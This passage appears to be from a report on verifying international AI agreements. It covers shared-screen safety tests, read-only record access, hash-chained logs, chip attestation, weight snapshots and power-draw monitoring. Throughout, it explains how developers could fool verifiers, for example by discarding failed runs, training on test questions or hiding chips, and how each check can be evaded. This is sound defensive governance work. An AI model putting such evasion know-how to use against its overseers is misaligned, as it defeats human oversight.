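This case is the closest precedent for accepting video from a host that might deceive, but it was easier than an AI inspection would be. The inspectors had a simple question about one building, and the answer was unlikely to change from one day to the next. Battle damage is visible from space, so they could compare the footage with evidence that Syria did not control. They also had people in the country, who had already visited most of the other sites in person, and used video only as an exception.

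The case shows that a verifier can sometimes let the host's staff carry the camera, provided the verifier controls the device and can check the result independently. Like the IAEA's cameras, this arrangement does not help with undeclared sites.

### A safety test on a shared screen

Suppose an AI agreement requires a developer to test its model on 500 dangerous requests before release, and the model must refuse at least 490. A verifier abroad watches the test on a shared screen. At the agreed time an engineer types a command, and the screen shows the model's name. Requests and answers scroll past for forty minutes, and then the program prints a score of 492.

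If the display is genuine, the verifier knows that a test ran at that time and produced the displayed answers and score. The test took about five seconds per request, which was too fast for anyone to read everything carefully. With a copy of the transcript, the verifier could recount the refusals and confirm that the score matches the answers.

Several important things remain unknown:

- The verifier does not know which model ran. The name on the screen is only a label, and better proof would have to come from logs and hardware.
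- Something besides the model may have affected the answers, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests and is missing from the released product.
- The developer may have trained the model on these 500 requests, so that it refuses them but not similar ones.
- The developer may have run the test before and discarded the failures.

Discarded runs matter because AI models usually generate text partly at random, so the same model can score differently from run to run. Suppose that this model has a 97% chance of refusing each request, independently of the others. It averages 485 refusals and should fail, but in any one run it has about an 11% chance of reaching the 490 needed to pass. If the developer records ten runs and sends only the best, the verifier has about a 70% chance of receiving a passing video (1 − 0.885¹⁰).

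A live test at a fixed time brings the chance back down to 11%, as long as the developer cannot replay a lucky run. Software can often repeat its random choices exactly if it starts from the same number, so the verifier should choose that number, or some of the requests, after the session begins. The verifier could also use pauses like those in the nuclear industry's procedure, for example by stopping the test after fifty requests, adding ten new ones, and copying the answers before the program calculates a score.

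The agreement could also require the developer to report its failed runs, as Boyle reported his failed experiments. But Boyle's readers were judging a wealthy gentleman who named respected witnesses, and even his accounts, as Shapin points out, included only a selection of what could go wrong. A verifier cannot tell from a list of failures whether the list is complete.

Even an honest demonstration shows only how the model behaves when everyone knows it is being tested. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) discusses the possibility that dishonest developers could recognise a verifier's questions, for example from the wording or the internet address, and fake the answers, though it notes that recognising them may be difficult. In a scheduled session, the developer already knows that the questions come from the verifier. Questions sent anonymously to the public version of the model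 would be harder to prepare for.

### When AI can generate the video

AI can now generate convincing video, and a frontier AI developer has more of the skill and computing power needed to do this than almost any other host. This mainly weakens video of rooms, machines and people as evidence. A shared screen was never strong evidence, because an ordinary program can display text prepared earlier.

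The verifier can guard against recorded video by making requests that the host cannot predict. The verifier might ask the camera operator to write down a number the verifier has just chosen, hold it next to a particular machine, then walk out through the nearest door without a break in the video. On a shared screen, the verifier could add a question written that morning. A recording cannot respond to such requests, so a correct response is good evidence that something live is at the other end.

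Unpredictable requests become less useful as video generators get fast enough to respond during the call. A slow or odd response might reveal a generated video, but a poor connection can look much the same. Such requests also don't help when the video is real but shows the wrong thing. An employee can hold the requested number next to a real rack of chips that has no part in the test, and whichever model the developer has connected will answer a new question on a shared screen.

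A camera that signs its video, like those the IAEA uses, addresses a different problem. The signatures let the verifier rule out video that was edited after recording or never came from the camera, provided that nobody has extracted the camera's secret signing key.

The camera's signature does not show that the scene was real. A camera will also sign a picture of a screen, so a host could in principle point it at generated video. Moving the camera around on request makes this harder. It also matters who owns the camera, because a signature from the developer's own phone shows only that the images came from that phone.

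Location checks can help establish where the camera is. Scher and Thiergart describe a method for AI chips that could also work for cameras. Servers in different parts of the world send the device a message and time its signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. A device that replies within 10 milliseconds must therefore be within 1,500 km of the server (10 × 300 ÷ 2, because the signal travels both ways). Timings from several servers can narrow down the area.

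The method could show that a camera is in the right part of a country, but not that it is in the right hall or which way it is pointing. It also depends on the camera's key staying secret. Scher and Thiergart warn that someone who extracted a chip's key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else, and the same would be true of a camera. The host would have the camera and its key for the whole inspection, and might be a government with excellent laboratories.

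The Syrian inspectors did not rely on their cameras alone, and a verifier at an AI laboratory would also need evidence from outside the video. Satellite images helped in Syria, but they could not confirm what is on a screen. The verifier would also have to get its camera to the laboratory and examine the seal afterwards. Without people in the country, it would have to post the camera to the host and ask the host to return it.

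## Read-only access to a developer's systems

Read-only access gives a verifier a login to the developer's systems, which lets it open and search records but not change them. The verifier can look through months of past work, including tests that nobody invited it to watch, whereas a shared screen shows only a single test that the developer knew the verifier would see. The developer still has to create the account and decide which systems it reaches.

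### Who picks the records

Similar arrangements give the host more control over what the verifier sees. When the FDA sends a drug factory a records request, the factory's staff find the documents and send them. In a facilitated view, an employee logs in and operates the system while the verifier watches and says what to open. The employee hears every request and can stall, or mistype a search so that it finds nothing. A verifier with its own login can follow up a suspicion without telling anyone, although the system probably logs what the account opened.

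Read-only access does not let a verifier run tests. The verifier can read that a model refused 492 of 500 dangerous requests, but cannot send the model any requests itself. A verifier that can only send requests to the model cannot find out how many failed tests the developer left out of its report.

During the pandemic, drug regulators tried both logging in to companies' systems themselves and watching an employee operate them. Inspectors expect direct access to documents whether or not they are on site, according to ICMRA, the regulators' coalition. Companies were sometimes apprehensive about this and offered to have an employee operate the system instead. The regulators accepted that if it did not harm the inspection, but it did not suit every site because it could take up too much staff time.

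Some companies had good reasons to hesitate about giving inspectors remote access. Contractors that run clinical trials often keep several clients' data in one system. Their confidentiality rules prevented remote access because an inspector would have seen other clients' trials. ICMRA's members concluded that such sites needed another way to give inspectors access. A cloud company that trains models for many AI developers on the same machines could raise the same objection.

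Two smaller lessons carry over to AI. Some inspectors needed training in a company's software before they could use it, and AI developers rely heavily on tools they built themselves. Regulators also expected documents to stay available until the inspection formally closed, because questions sometimes came up while they were writing the report.

### Chinese audit papers, read in Hong Kong

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) is an American regulator that inspects the auditors of companies listed in the United States, largely by reading their work papers, the files in which auditors record what they checked and found. Until 2022 it had never had complete access to audit firms in mainland China and Hong Kong.

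That August, the PCAOB signed a protocol with China's securities regulator and finance ministry. The PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* on the protocol describes the terms. Inspectors could see complete, unredacted work papers and keep what they needed. They could also directly interview anyone involved in the audits. The PCAOB alone chose which firms and audits to inspect, without consulting the Chinese authorities. For some data, inspectors had to use view-only procedures, which let them read it without taking a copy.

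The PCAOB inspected the files in Hong Kong rather than from Washington. It sent more than 30 staff there to test whether China would keep to the protocol, according to a second PCAOB *FACT SHEET*, on the results. Accounting Today's *PCAOB gives China a passing grade on inspection access* reported that the inspection teams were more than twice the usual size and stayed three weeks longer than normal. They picked eight audits by two firms, KPMG Huazhen in mainland China and PricewaterhouseCoopers in Hong Kong. Some of the audits were of large state-owned enterprises or companies in sensitive industries, which Chinese authorities had previously kept off limits.

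In December 2022 the PCAOB announced that it had complete access. Its chair, Erica Williams, warned that this was not "a clean bill of health" for the firms. In inspection reports published the following year, the PCAOB found that both firms had unacceptable rates of seriously deficient audits, in which the firm had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. Reading the original papers exposed poor work that the firms' signed opinions had not revealed.

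The Chinese regulator gave a different account of the same inspections, which Orrick's *PCAOB Secures Complete Inspection Access to Audits of Chinese Companies* (2022) summarises. It said that the Americans received the papers through Chinese authorities and held interviews with Chinese participation, and that the Chinese side altered some personal data to meet its information security rules. This is hard to reconcile with access to complete papers, but the two accounts might both be true if the inspectors saw the originals on site and the Chinese side altered only the copies they took away.

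If a host government removes personal data from records before an AI verifier sees them, it could remove other information too. The verifier should try to avoid having to guess whether that happened. Inspectors in the room can ask to see the originals, which is harder to insist on by email.

China agreed to all this under pressure. When Orrick wrote, the law would have banned US trading in the affected companies' shares after three consecutive years without complete access.

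### Huawei's source code in Britain

Britain's arrangement with Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker, gave the verifier access to software, which is closer to what an AI verifier would read. In 2010 Huawei opened a centre in Oxfordshire where staff with British security clearance examined the source code of equipment used in British networks. Huawei owned and paid for the centre. From 2014 an oversight board led by British cyber-security officials published yearly reports on the centre's work.

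Source code is the text that programmers write. Another program has to turn it into a binary, a file of machine instructions, before a machine can run it. In principle, anyone who repeats this step with the same code and tools can get an identical file. The centre's staff tried to produce identical files to confirm that the code they had read was the code running in British networks.

The centre's staff had great difficulty confirming that the source code they were reading matched the software on the equipment, because Huawei's build process was too complicated and too poorly controlled to give the same result reliably. Partly for this reason, the oversight board said in 2018 that it could offer only limited assurance about the risks to national security. The centre's access did allow its staff to find serious and widespread defects in Huawei's engineering by 2019, which British officials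 did not attribute to interference by the Chinese state. But for much of the equipment, the staff still could not be sure they had the right code.

The equivalent check on an AI model is harder. A verifier would have to repeat the training run to confirm that the training code produced the weights. That could take thousands of chips several weeks, and small differences in how the chips order their arithmetic can change the result. Scher and Thiergart discuss re-running only part of a declared workload. For example, the verifier could start from one saved checkpoint, repeat a short stretch of training and check that the result closely matches the next checkpoint. This would have to happen in a data centre that both countries trust with the developer's secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call a tall order.

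A verifier can more easily check whether the developer released the model it tested. A computer can calculate a short fingerprint from a file of weights, and changing even one number in the file gives a different fingerprint. The verifier can compare the fingerprint recorded alongside the test results to that of the file on the machines that serve customers. The reliability of this comparison depends on the verifier's access to those machines, because a developer that reports both fingerprints itself can report matching ones even if the models differ.

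### What outsiders can see at AI developers today

Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose AI models, meaning those that can do many different tasks, including models from foreign developers. The Commission can demand access through a programming interface or other technical means, including the source code. It can use this power when a provider's documents leave it unclear whether the provider is complying, or to investigate serious EU-wide risks. It can also appoint independent experts to do the evaluation.

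The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models took effect on 2 August 2026 and apply to any company that puts such a model on the EU market, wherever it is based. Most foreign providers must appoint a representative inside the Union. A provider that refuses the Commission access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

An interface would let the Commission's experts run their own tests, and source code would let them study how the system works. But Article 92 gives them no general login to a developer's internal records. The Commission can request documents under a separate article, which the provider then finds and sends. The law gives the Commission little power over a model that a developer keeps for its own use or sells only outside the EU.

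METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, has had much deeper access by agreement with developers. In a pilot in February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let it use their most capable internal models, as METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes.

Later in the year METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Over eleven weeks from 12 August, METR examined internal data and held about fifteen interviews, using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic did not pay METR. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of the data it received, which includes training metrics, the computing power used in each area, benchmark scores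 for internal models and forecasts for a future model.

METR had read access in a broad sense, but it was closer to a generous records request than to an unrestricted login. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR neither asked to try the unreleased models nor was given the chance. Anthropic also dropped one planned check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion about how the company divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. That division could matter a great deal under an agreement on safety training.

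In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on clearly defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate was uncertain enough that METR would not have been surprised by a multiple as low as 1.3 or as high as three. Readers cannot check much of the reasoning because Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and, according to METR, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material.

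The access still made a difference. Anthropic's public risk report that August said that AI was speeding up the company's research, but not yet by a factor of two. METR also read the private version. Brinsa reports that its central estimate was just below two and that the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

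Anthropic widened METR's access in October 2026, when it began giving a METR team what Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls employee-like access. Six METR employees now have company equipment, a workspace in Anthropic's offices and internal tools similar to those Anthropic's own risk assessment teams use, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic has compared the six to the resident examiners whom bank regulators place inside large banks.

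Under the new, narrower terms on redaction, Anthropic cannot veto publication and can require redactions only in categories set in advance, though it decides what falls into them. Examples include customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architectures, according to the Ukrainian journalist Сизов (2026) in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

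OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms, which let the assessors see model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring records, depending on the assessment. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised. One assessor, Apollo Research, may publish what it learns from staff conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can also disclose that OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

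All these arrangements depend on the developer's agreement to cooperate, and most of the developers are in the same country as the assessor. The arrangements show what a verifier could learn with good access, but a rival government should not expect the same terms.

### Checking one record against another

A foreign verifier would want access to the records staff use in their daily work, because these were not written for an inspector. Five kinds of record would be especially useful.

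| Record | What it contains | A gap to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Run registry | The training runs, with their dates and purposes | A job that used many chips but has no entry |
| Job scheduler | Which jobs ran on which chips, and for how long | More chip-hours than the registered runs explain |
| Code changes | A dated history of every edit and who made it | An edit to the test program just before a passing result |
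| Test results | Questions, raw answers and scores | Scores without answers, or missing run numbers |
| Release approvals | Who approved the model, and on what evidence | An approval that cites tests of another version |

Suppose the registry lists a safety training run that used 2,000 chips for six days in March, or 288,000 chip-hours (2,000 × 24 × 6). The scheduler shows that the same project used 336,000 chip-hours that week. The extra 48,000 is enough to run all 2,000 chips for one more day. Perhaps a job crashed and an engineer restarted it, in which case there should be error messages. Or the team may have done more training that it never registered.

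Suppose the developer ran its safety tests on 14 April and approved the release on 20 April. The fingerprint of the released weights differs from the one in the test results. The code history shows that on 17 April an engineer added further training to make the model's answers shorter. The engineer may not have known that this could affect safety, but the developer has released a model it did not test. A verifier who saw only the test report and the approval would have found nothing wrong.

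The verifier also needs the history of the software around the model. The policy chief of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, pointed out that this software can affect how well an AI agent performs, EconoTimes reported. Its code could also show whether a filter had helped the model pass a safety test.

Raw records also let reviewers catch mistakes in summaries. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report, it found that the company had counted one missing answer as negative in its summary of a staff survey. The error was small and probably innocent, but someone with only the summary could not have spotted it.

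Cross-checks make deception harder. To hide the extra day of training, the developer would have to change the scheduler's records and everything that depends on them, such as storage logs and the cloud company's bill. Its staff might also remember the job. A developer that planned the deception from the start would find this easier, because it could give the job a harmless name in every record. If the host can rewrite old records without leaving a trace, agreement between them is much weaker evidence.

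A verifier cannot read everything, so it should choose at random which entries to examine closely. If the developer chose them, it could leave out any it had described falsely. Suppose a registry lists 400 runs and the developer has described eight of them falsely. A verifier that picks 40 at random has about a 57% chance of including at least one of the eight, and one that picks 120 has about a 94% chance. Even then, the verifier might not recognise the description as false.

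### Runs that appear in no record

The main objection to read-only access is that sampling cannot find a run that is missing from the registry. The verifier can read only the systems that the host has connected to the account. A developer could keep a second cluster of chips with its own registry, or do the sensitive work in a subsidiary that the agreement does not mention.

Records can also be missing from view within a single system. Many programs leave out records that an account has no permission to see, so a search that hides ten results looks the same as one that hides none. The verifier can ask for a list of the account's permissions and repeat some searches on an ordinary engineer's computer, but it would still have to trust that the engineer's view was complete.

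The scope of an agreement can create the same problem openly. METR's first alignment assessment at OpenAI covers the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which the model learns from graded attempts. METR can set its own priorities and take samples within that run, but it will learn little about other runs. This is a sensible way to start a voluntary programme, but in a treaty the verifier should choose the run, as the PCAOB chose which audits to inspect.

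The best reply to the objection is that a large developer needs accurate records to do its work. Hundreds of people have to find the right checkpoint, avoid repeating one another's experiments and share a limited number of chips. If the developer showed the verifier a false registry, it would also have to maintain the real one and keep the two consistent wherever they overlapped. Many employees would know about the deception, and any of them might disclose it.

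This argument is persuasive for a secret project that involves much of the company, but less so for a small team with its own machines. In that case, the verifier can instead use the chip-hour calculation described earlier. However, the scheduler only shows what the known chips did, and the developer can leave a whole cluster out of its records, so read-only access works far better once somebody has counted the chips independently.

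### Reading without giving away secrets

Developers' other main objection is that the verifier would learn too much. A run registry shows which experiments a company thought worth paying for, and the code shows how it trains its models. Anthropic said it redacted METR's report to protect confidential information that could help other developers go faster. According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

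The objection is stronger between rival countries. METR does not build frontier models, so Anthropic could let it read the evidence and then control what METR published. If the verifier is a government with its own AI developers, the secrets would be exposed as soon as its officials read the evidence, so redacting the final report would not help.

Secrets are also hard to remove without losing useful evidence, because the two often overlap. Most of what METR found most informative was also what Anthropic most wanted to keep private. But the overlap varies with the question. In the pilot with four developers earlier in the year, METR reported that, apart from exceptions it noted, the redacted information had not been important to its conclusions.

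Checking that a developer ran a required set of safety tests may require access to fewer secrets than measuring how fast its research is moving. The verifier would need the test questions, answers, dates, fingerprints of the weights and chip-hours, but not usually the training data or details of the model's design. Confirming that the developer did the required safety training is more intrusive, since that training may use some of the company's best methods.

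A country could also limit access to inspectors it trusts, such as inspectors from a third country, who would examine the records and tell the rival government only whether the developer had complied. The rival government would then have to rely on the inspectors' judgement for whatever it could not see, much as METR's readers rely on METR's. The government might accept this if it had helped to choose the inspectors, and if the inspectors had to disclose every refusal and redaction.

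The inspectors should see the material both before and after redaction. Anthropic gave METR unredacted and redacted drafts of an earlier report on sabotage by its models, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Someone who has read both versions can judge whether the redacted parts would change the conclusion. A neutral arbitrator could settle disputes over what to remove, which would be fairer than leaving the decision to the developer.

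Even an honest verifier can leak secrets if someone breaks into its computers. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they use codenames for it. Yet in August, METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models. In May, they probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near misses. An international inspectorate with logins to several frontier developers would attract much more capable attackers.

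A remote login carries a greater risk of data theft than a visit. It creates a connection from abroad into the developer's systems, and the verifier's own computer may store whatever appears on the screen. If inspectors use the developer's computers in its offices, as METR's team does at Anthropic, the company can keep the data inside its own network. A developer that worries mainly about theft may therefore prefer to admit a few inspectors rather than give a foreign government a login, though it would prefer the login if it worried more about what inspectors might notice in the building.

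## Tamper-evident logs and hardware attestation

A verifier with read-only access can compare records, but this proves little if the developer can rewrite them beforehand. A tamper-evident log makes later changes detectable, using cryptography that is decades old and requires little computation. It is much harder to show that the entries were true when written.

### Hashes, signatures and chains

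A hash function takes a file of any size and produces a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The fingerprint of a weights file, described earlier, is a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 64 characters whether the file is one word or a terabyte of weights. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash, or to work back from a hash to an unknown file.

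A developer can therefore send a hash abroad without revealing the contents. If an entry is easy to guess, such as "pass" or "fail", the verifier could hash both words and see which one matches. To prevent this, the developer adds a random number to each entry before hashing it, and reveals the number only when it shows the entry.

A digital signature shows who sent something. The signer keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check that the holder of the secret key signed that exact file. A developer that signs its hashes cannot later deny having sent them, but the signature is not evidence that the signed statement is true.

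To build a log that resists editing, the developer hashes each new entry together with the previous hash:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i)

H is the hash function, and h(i) is the hash after entry i. Each hash depends on every earlier entry, so the hashes form a chain.

Suppose a developer writes ten log entries a day for ten days and sends the latest hash abroad each evening. The verifier then has h(10), h(20) and so on up to h(100). A week later, the developer edits entry 40, which recorded a failed safety test, to show a pass. This changes h(40) and, because each hash depends on the one before, every later hash up to h(100). The developer can recompute all 61 hashes in a fraction of a second, and the edited log will look consistent to anyone who has nothing to compare it with.

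When the verifier asks for the log and recomputes the chain, the hash at entry 100 does not match the one it received on the tenth evening. Since h(30) still matches and h(40) does not, the verifier can also tell that the earliest change is in entries 31 to 40.

The developer can still rewrite an entry until it sends the next hash, because the protection comes from the copy held abroad. Hourly hashes would leave less time for this than daily ones. The verifier can also send a new random number each day for the developer to include in the next entry. This shows that the developer added that entry and any later ones to the chain after the verifier chose the number. During remote inspections, drug regulators worried that they could not tell what had happened to a document before it reached them. The random numbers and hashes together would largely solve this problem.

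### What an unbroken chain can hide

A tamper-evident log reveals later changes to an entry, but the entry may be false when somebody writes it. An engineer could log a round of safety training that never took place, or describe training that removes a model's refusals as a test of new chips. The log would still make lying harder, because the developer has to settle on its story before it knows which records the verifier will ask for, and cannot change the story unnoticed if another record contradicts it.

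The developer may also not log a job in the first place. If entries are numbered, deleting one leaves a visible gap, but a job that was never logged leaves no gap. Software that logs each job automatically when it starts would help when engineers forget, but the developer controls that software too.

Finally, a machine may never have been connected to the log. An accurate and complete record of 10,000 chips does not show another 2,000 in a different city. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that this weakness affects almost every proposal to slow AI development by limiting what developers may use, because a developer can do the prohibited work on chips that nobody effectively monitors.

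Evidence from the chips themselves could expose false and missing entries, but not an unconnected machine.

### Chips that sign for their own work

Wasil and colleagues think that even inspectors inside a data centre probably couldn't detect an unauthorised training run without chips that log their own activity.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 report by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes how chips could attest to the work they run. The manufacturer builds a secret signing key into each chip. When the chip starts, secure boot allows it to run only approved system software, the layer beneath the developer's programs. This software monitors the chip's work and signs certificates about it. It might certify that a model came from certain code and data, or that certain answers came from a certain model. The log would then rely on the chip's attestation instead of an engineer's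 description.

A dishonest developer might throw away an incriminating certificate. To make this detectable, the chip could count the certificates it issues and keep the total in storage that the developer cannot alter. If the count is 912 and the verifier has received 911, one is missing. The verifier includes a fresh random number when it asks for the count, so that the developer cannot reuse an old answer. Alternatively, the chips could limit their own functions until the verifier confirms that it has received their certificates. Governments may dislike this option, since a rival could use it to disable their data centres.

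An unsolved part of the design is how the system software can tell which of the numbers passing through a chip are the model's weights and which are training data, even if the developer has disguised them.

A trusted execution environment is a closed-off part of a computer whose contents the machine's owner should be unable to read or change. Chip companies call the technique confidential computing. It suits safety tests well because the developer wants to keep its weights secret and the verifier wants to keep its questions secret. Both first examine the test program, then send their encrypted material to the environment, which runs the test and releases only a signed result. NVIDIA, Huawei and Google have built or announced versions, and the British government's AI Security Institute has used the technique in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined.

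Hardware attestation would remove several weaknesses of a test on a shared screen. The signed result could include the hash of the weights, so the verifier would know which model ran. The developer would not see the questions, so it could not train the model on them, and counting the certificates would reveal any failed runs it had discarded. Scher and Thiergart suggest checking that the released product runs the same code and weights as the test. In 2024 they expected basic versions of these techniques soon, but doubted that existing chips were secure enough against a well-resourced government.

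### Snapshots of the weights

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed an early and influential design. It works because the data, settings and starting point almost exactly determine the weights at any stage of a training run, so someone who knows the weights can test the developer's account of how it produced them.

Software built into each chip would pause the work at random moments and save a hash of the weights in the chip's memory. The timing has to be random because a developer that knew the schedule could swap in harmless weights just beforehand. Later, the verifier would pick some chips and read the stored hashes. For each hash, the developer would have to produce a training transcript, which contains the data in order, the settings and the checkpoints. The verifier would then check whether the transcript leads to weights with that hash. Shavit would treat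 a refusal to produce a transcript as a sign of guilt, as in a financial audit.

The verifier only has to check a sample of the chips. Suppose each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, as in Shavit's example, and a developer secretly uses 500 of its 10,000 chips for a 30-day run. A randomly chosen chip has a 5% chance of having been used. If it was, it has a 95% chance of holding at least one snapshot from the run (1 − e⁻³). Each chip checked therefore has about a 4.75% chance of exposing the run, and a sample of 48 chips has about a 90% chance (1 − 0.9525⁴⁸).

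Shavit estimated that 232 inspectors worldwide could detect a training run of about 10²⁵ operations (single additions or multiplications) among ten million chips. The IAEA had 280 inspectors at the time.

The design is much weaker against small jobs, such as fine-tuning existing large models, and Shavit excludes them from its scope. If a developer used 100 chips for six hours to remove a model's safety behaviour, the job would leave an average of only two or three snapshots in the whole building. Shavit also expects that some chips would have to be exempt for now, because nobody has a reliable way to make a chip distinguish AI training from other heavy computation, such as climate modelling.

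### Re-running a random part

To check a transcript, the verifier can use the partial re-run described earlier, repeating a few stretches between checkpoints that it picks at random.

Suppose a run has 200 such stretches and the verifier repeats ten of them, using 5% of the original compute. If the developer invented 40 of the 200, the verifier has about a 90% chance of picking at least one of those. If the developer invented only one, the chance is 5%. Sampling is therefore likely to expose a developer that invented a large share of a run, but it will probably miss a short invented stretch in an otherwise real one.

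The verifier cannot require an exact match, because the chips' arithmetic varies slightly. *OVIG* (2026) calls exact replay difficult to deploy in training systems optimised for speed. It proposes comparing gradients, the adjustments that training makes to the weights, and accepting differences within a measured range. In *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), an AI company's customer recomputes selected blocks of work inside a trusted execution environment. The stored data must match its hash exactly, but the arithmetic may differ slightly. This design covers fine-tuning, so it comes close to what a check on safety training would need. Any tolerance gives a dishonest developer some room to cheat, and a treaty would have to set it more carefully than a commercial contract would.

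Even if the match is good, the developer could have constructed the transcript afterwards to fit. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists conditions that would make this harder. The developer would have to start from verifiably random weights and use the data in a verifiably random order. The verifier could also check that each checkpoint has memorized its most recent training data best, as tends to happen in real training. Researchers have tested these conditions only a little, and random order is impossible when the model generates its own data during training. This is the case in much reinforcement learning, which developers use heavily in post-training.

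Proposals usually place the re-running on a trusted cluster, a small set of computers with no outside connection. In the version Baker and colleagues describe, the verifier supplies, guards and operates the computers. The host controls the space around them, blocks radio signals and checks that people leaving take out only the agreed result. Each side guards against the threat it cares about, so neither has to trust the other's equipment.

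### Prototypes from 2026

Some newer methods don't require trusting the developer's chips. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a prototype that attaches a mathematical proof to a model's answer. The developer first commits to a particular model, and the proof shows, without revealing the weights, that this model produced the answer.

*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the method has an overhead of 70 to 95 times. If running time grows in proportion, the forty-minute test of 500 dangerous requests described earlier would take 47 to 63 hours on the same machines. A developer could easily make time for that before a release. Proving every answer it gives the public would be impractical, but the verifier could ask for proofs of a random sample to check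 that the model on sale is the one that passed.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports a method that takes milliseconds where earlier ones took minutes. It saves time by relying on a statistical pattern in which two models that give sufficiently different answers also differ in their internal activity. That may satisfy a customer who suspects a provider of substituting a cheaper model, but a government would also want to know whether a capable developer could design a model that breaks the pattern.

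Neither method proves anything about training. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) also measured the overhead of proofs for training, but only for small-scale runs and a light form of fine-tuning. According to *OVIG*, current proof systems have too much overhead for the routine training of large models.

Another approach measures chips from the outside. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a coil to record the electric current drawn by an AI chip over 23.4 hours. A program learned what the current looked like when the chip was idle or answering requests, and raised an alarm at anything else. It flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained prohibited training, including training disguised in five ways. It also caught all 188 episodes in which the operator alternated hidden training with permitted work, with a median delay of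 three seconds.

These results are better than earlier writing on verification suggested. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought it would probably be difficult to classify a chip's work from its power use if a government was trying to deceive the verifier. But Kimpson's monitor had an easier task than it would under a safety agreement, because it treated all training as forbidden. Under an agreement, the developer is supposed to do safety training, and the sensor would have to distinguish it from other training. The experiment did not test this.

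False alarms could also be a problem. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 10,000 separately monitored chips would produce about 818,000 false alarms in a month (7.2 million chip-hours ÷ 8.8). One alarm is too few to estimate the rate well, and combining readings from many chips would probably reduce it, but a large data centre would need a far lower rate.

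The most serious weakness is in the reference recording, from which the program learns what permitted work looks like. If the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor can miss later training without raising any unusual alarms. The verifier therefore needs to know what the chip was doing during the recording.

None of these tools is ready for a treaty. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, suggests that an agreement to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centres reopen.

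### Accounting for the chip-hours

With a reliable log, the verifier can use the chip-hour calculation described earlier to calculate the most computing that the log could leave out. For example, 10,000 chips have 7.2 million chip-hours in a 720-hour month. If the log accounts for 95% of them, 360,000 remain, equivalent to 500 chips working for the whole month.

To see what those chips could train, the verifier converts the time into operations. If each chip manages an effective 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the unexplained work comes to at most:

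500 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 720 × 3,600 ≈ 5 × 10²³ operations

The table shows how long the 500 chips would need for various jobs. Shavit gives the figures for the three named models. For illustration, the fine-tuning job assumes a model that uses 100 billion weights to process each piece of text, 500 million pieces of training text, and the usual rule of thumb of six operations per weight per piece.

| Training job | Operations | Time on 500 chips |
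|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning (illustration) | 3 × 10²⁰ | 25 minutes |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3.1 × 10²³ | 18 days |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 5.8 × 10²³ | 33 days |
| PaLM (2022) | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 5 months |
| A run of 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ | 16 years |

In one data centre of this size, logs that explain 95% of the work can rule out a secret training run of 10²⁶ operations but not one as large as GPT-3's, and today's methods would produce a much better model from the same amount of computation. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* explains that developers now gain a lot from synthetic data, post-training and distillation, in which one model learns from another's output. A developer that already has a frontier model could use its answers to train a smaller one within the unexplained 5%.

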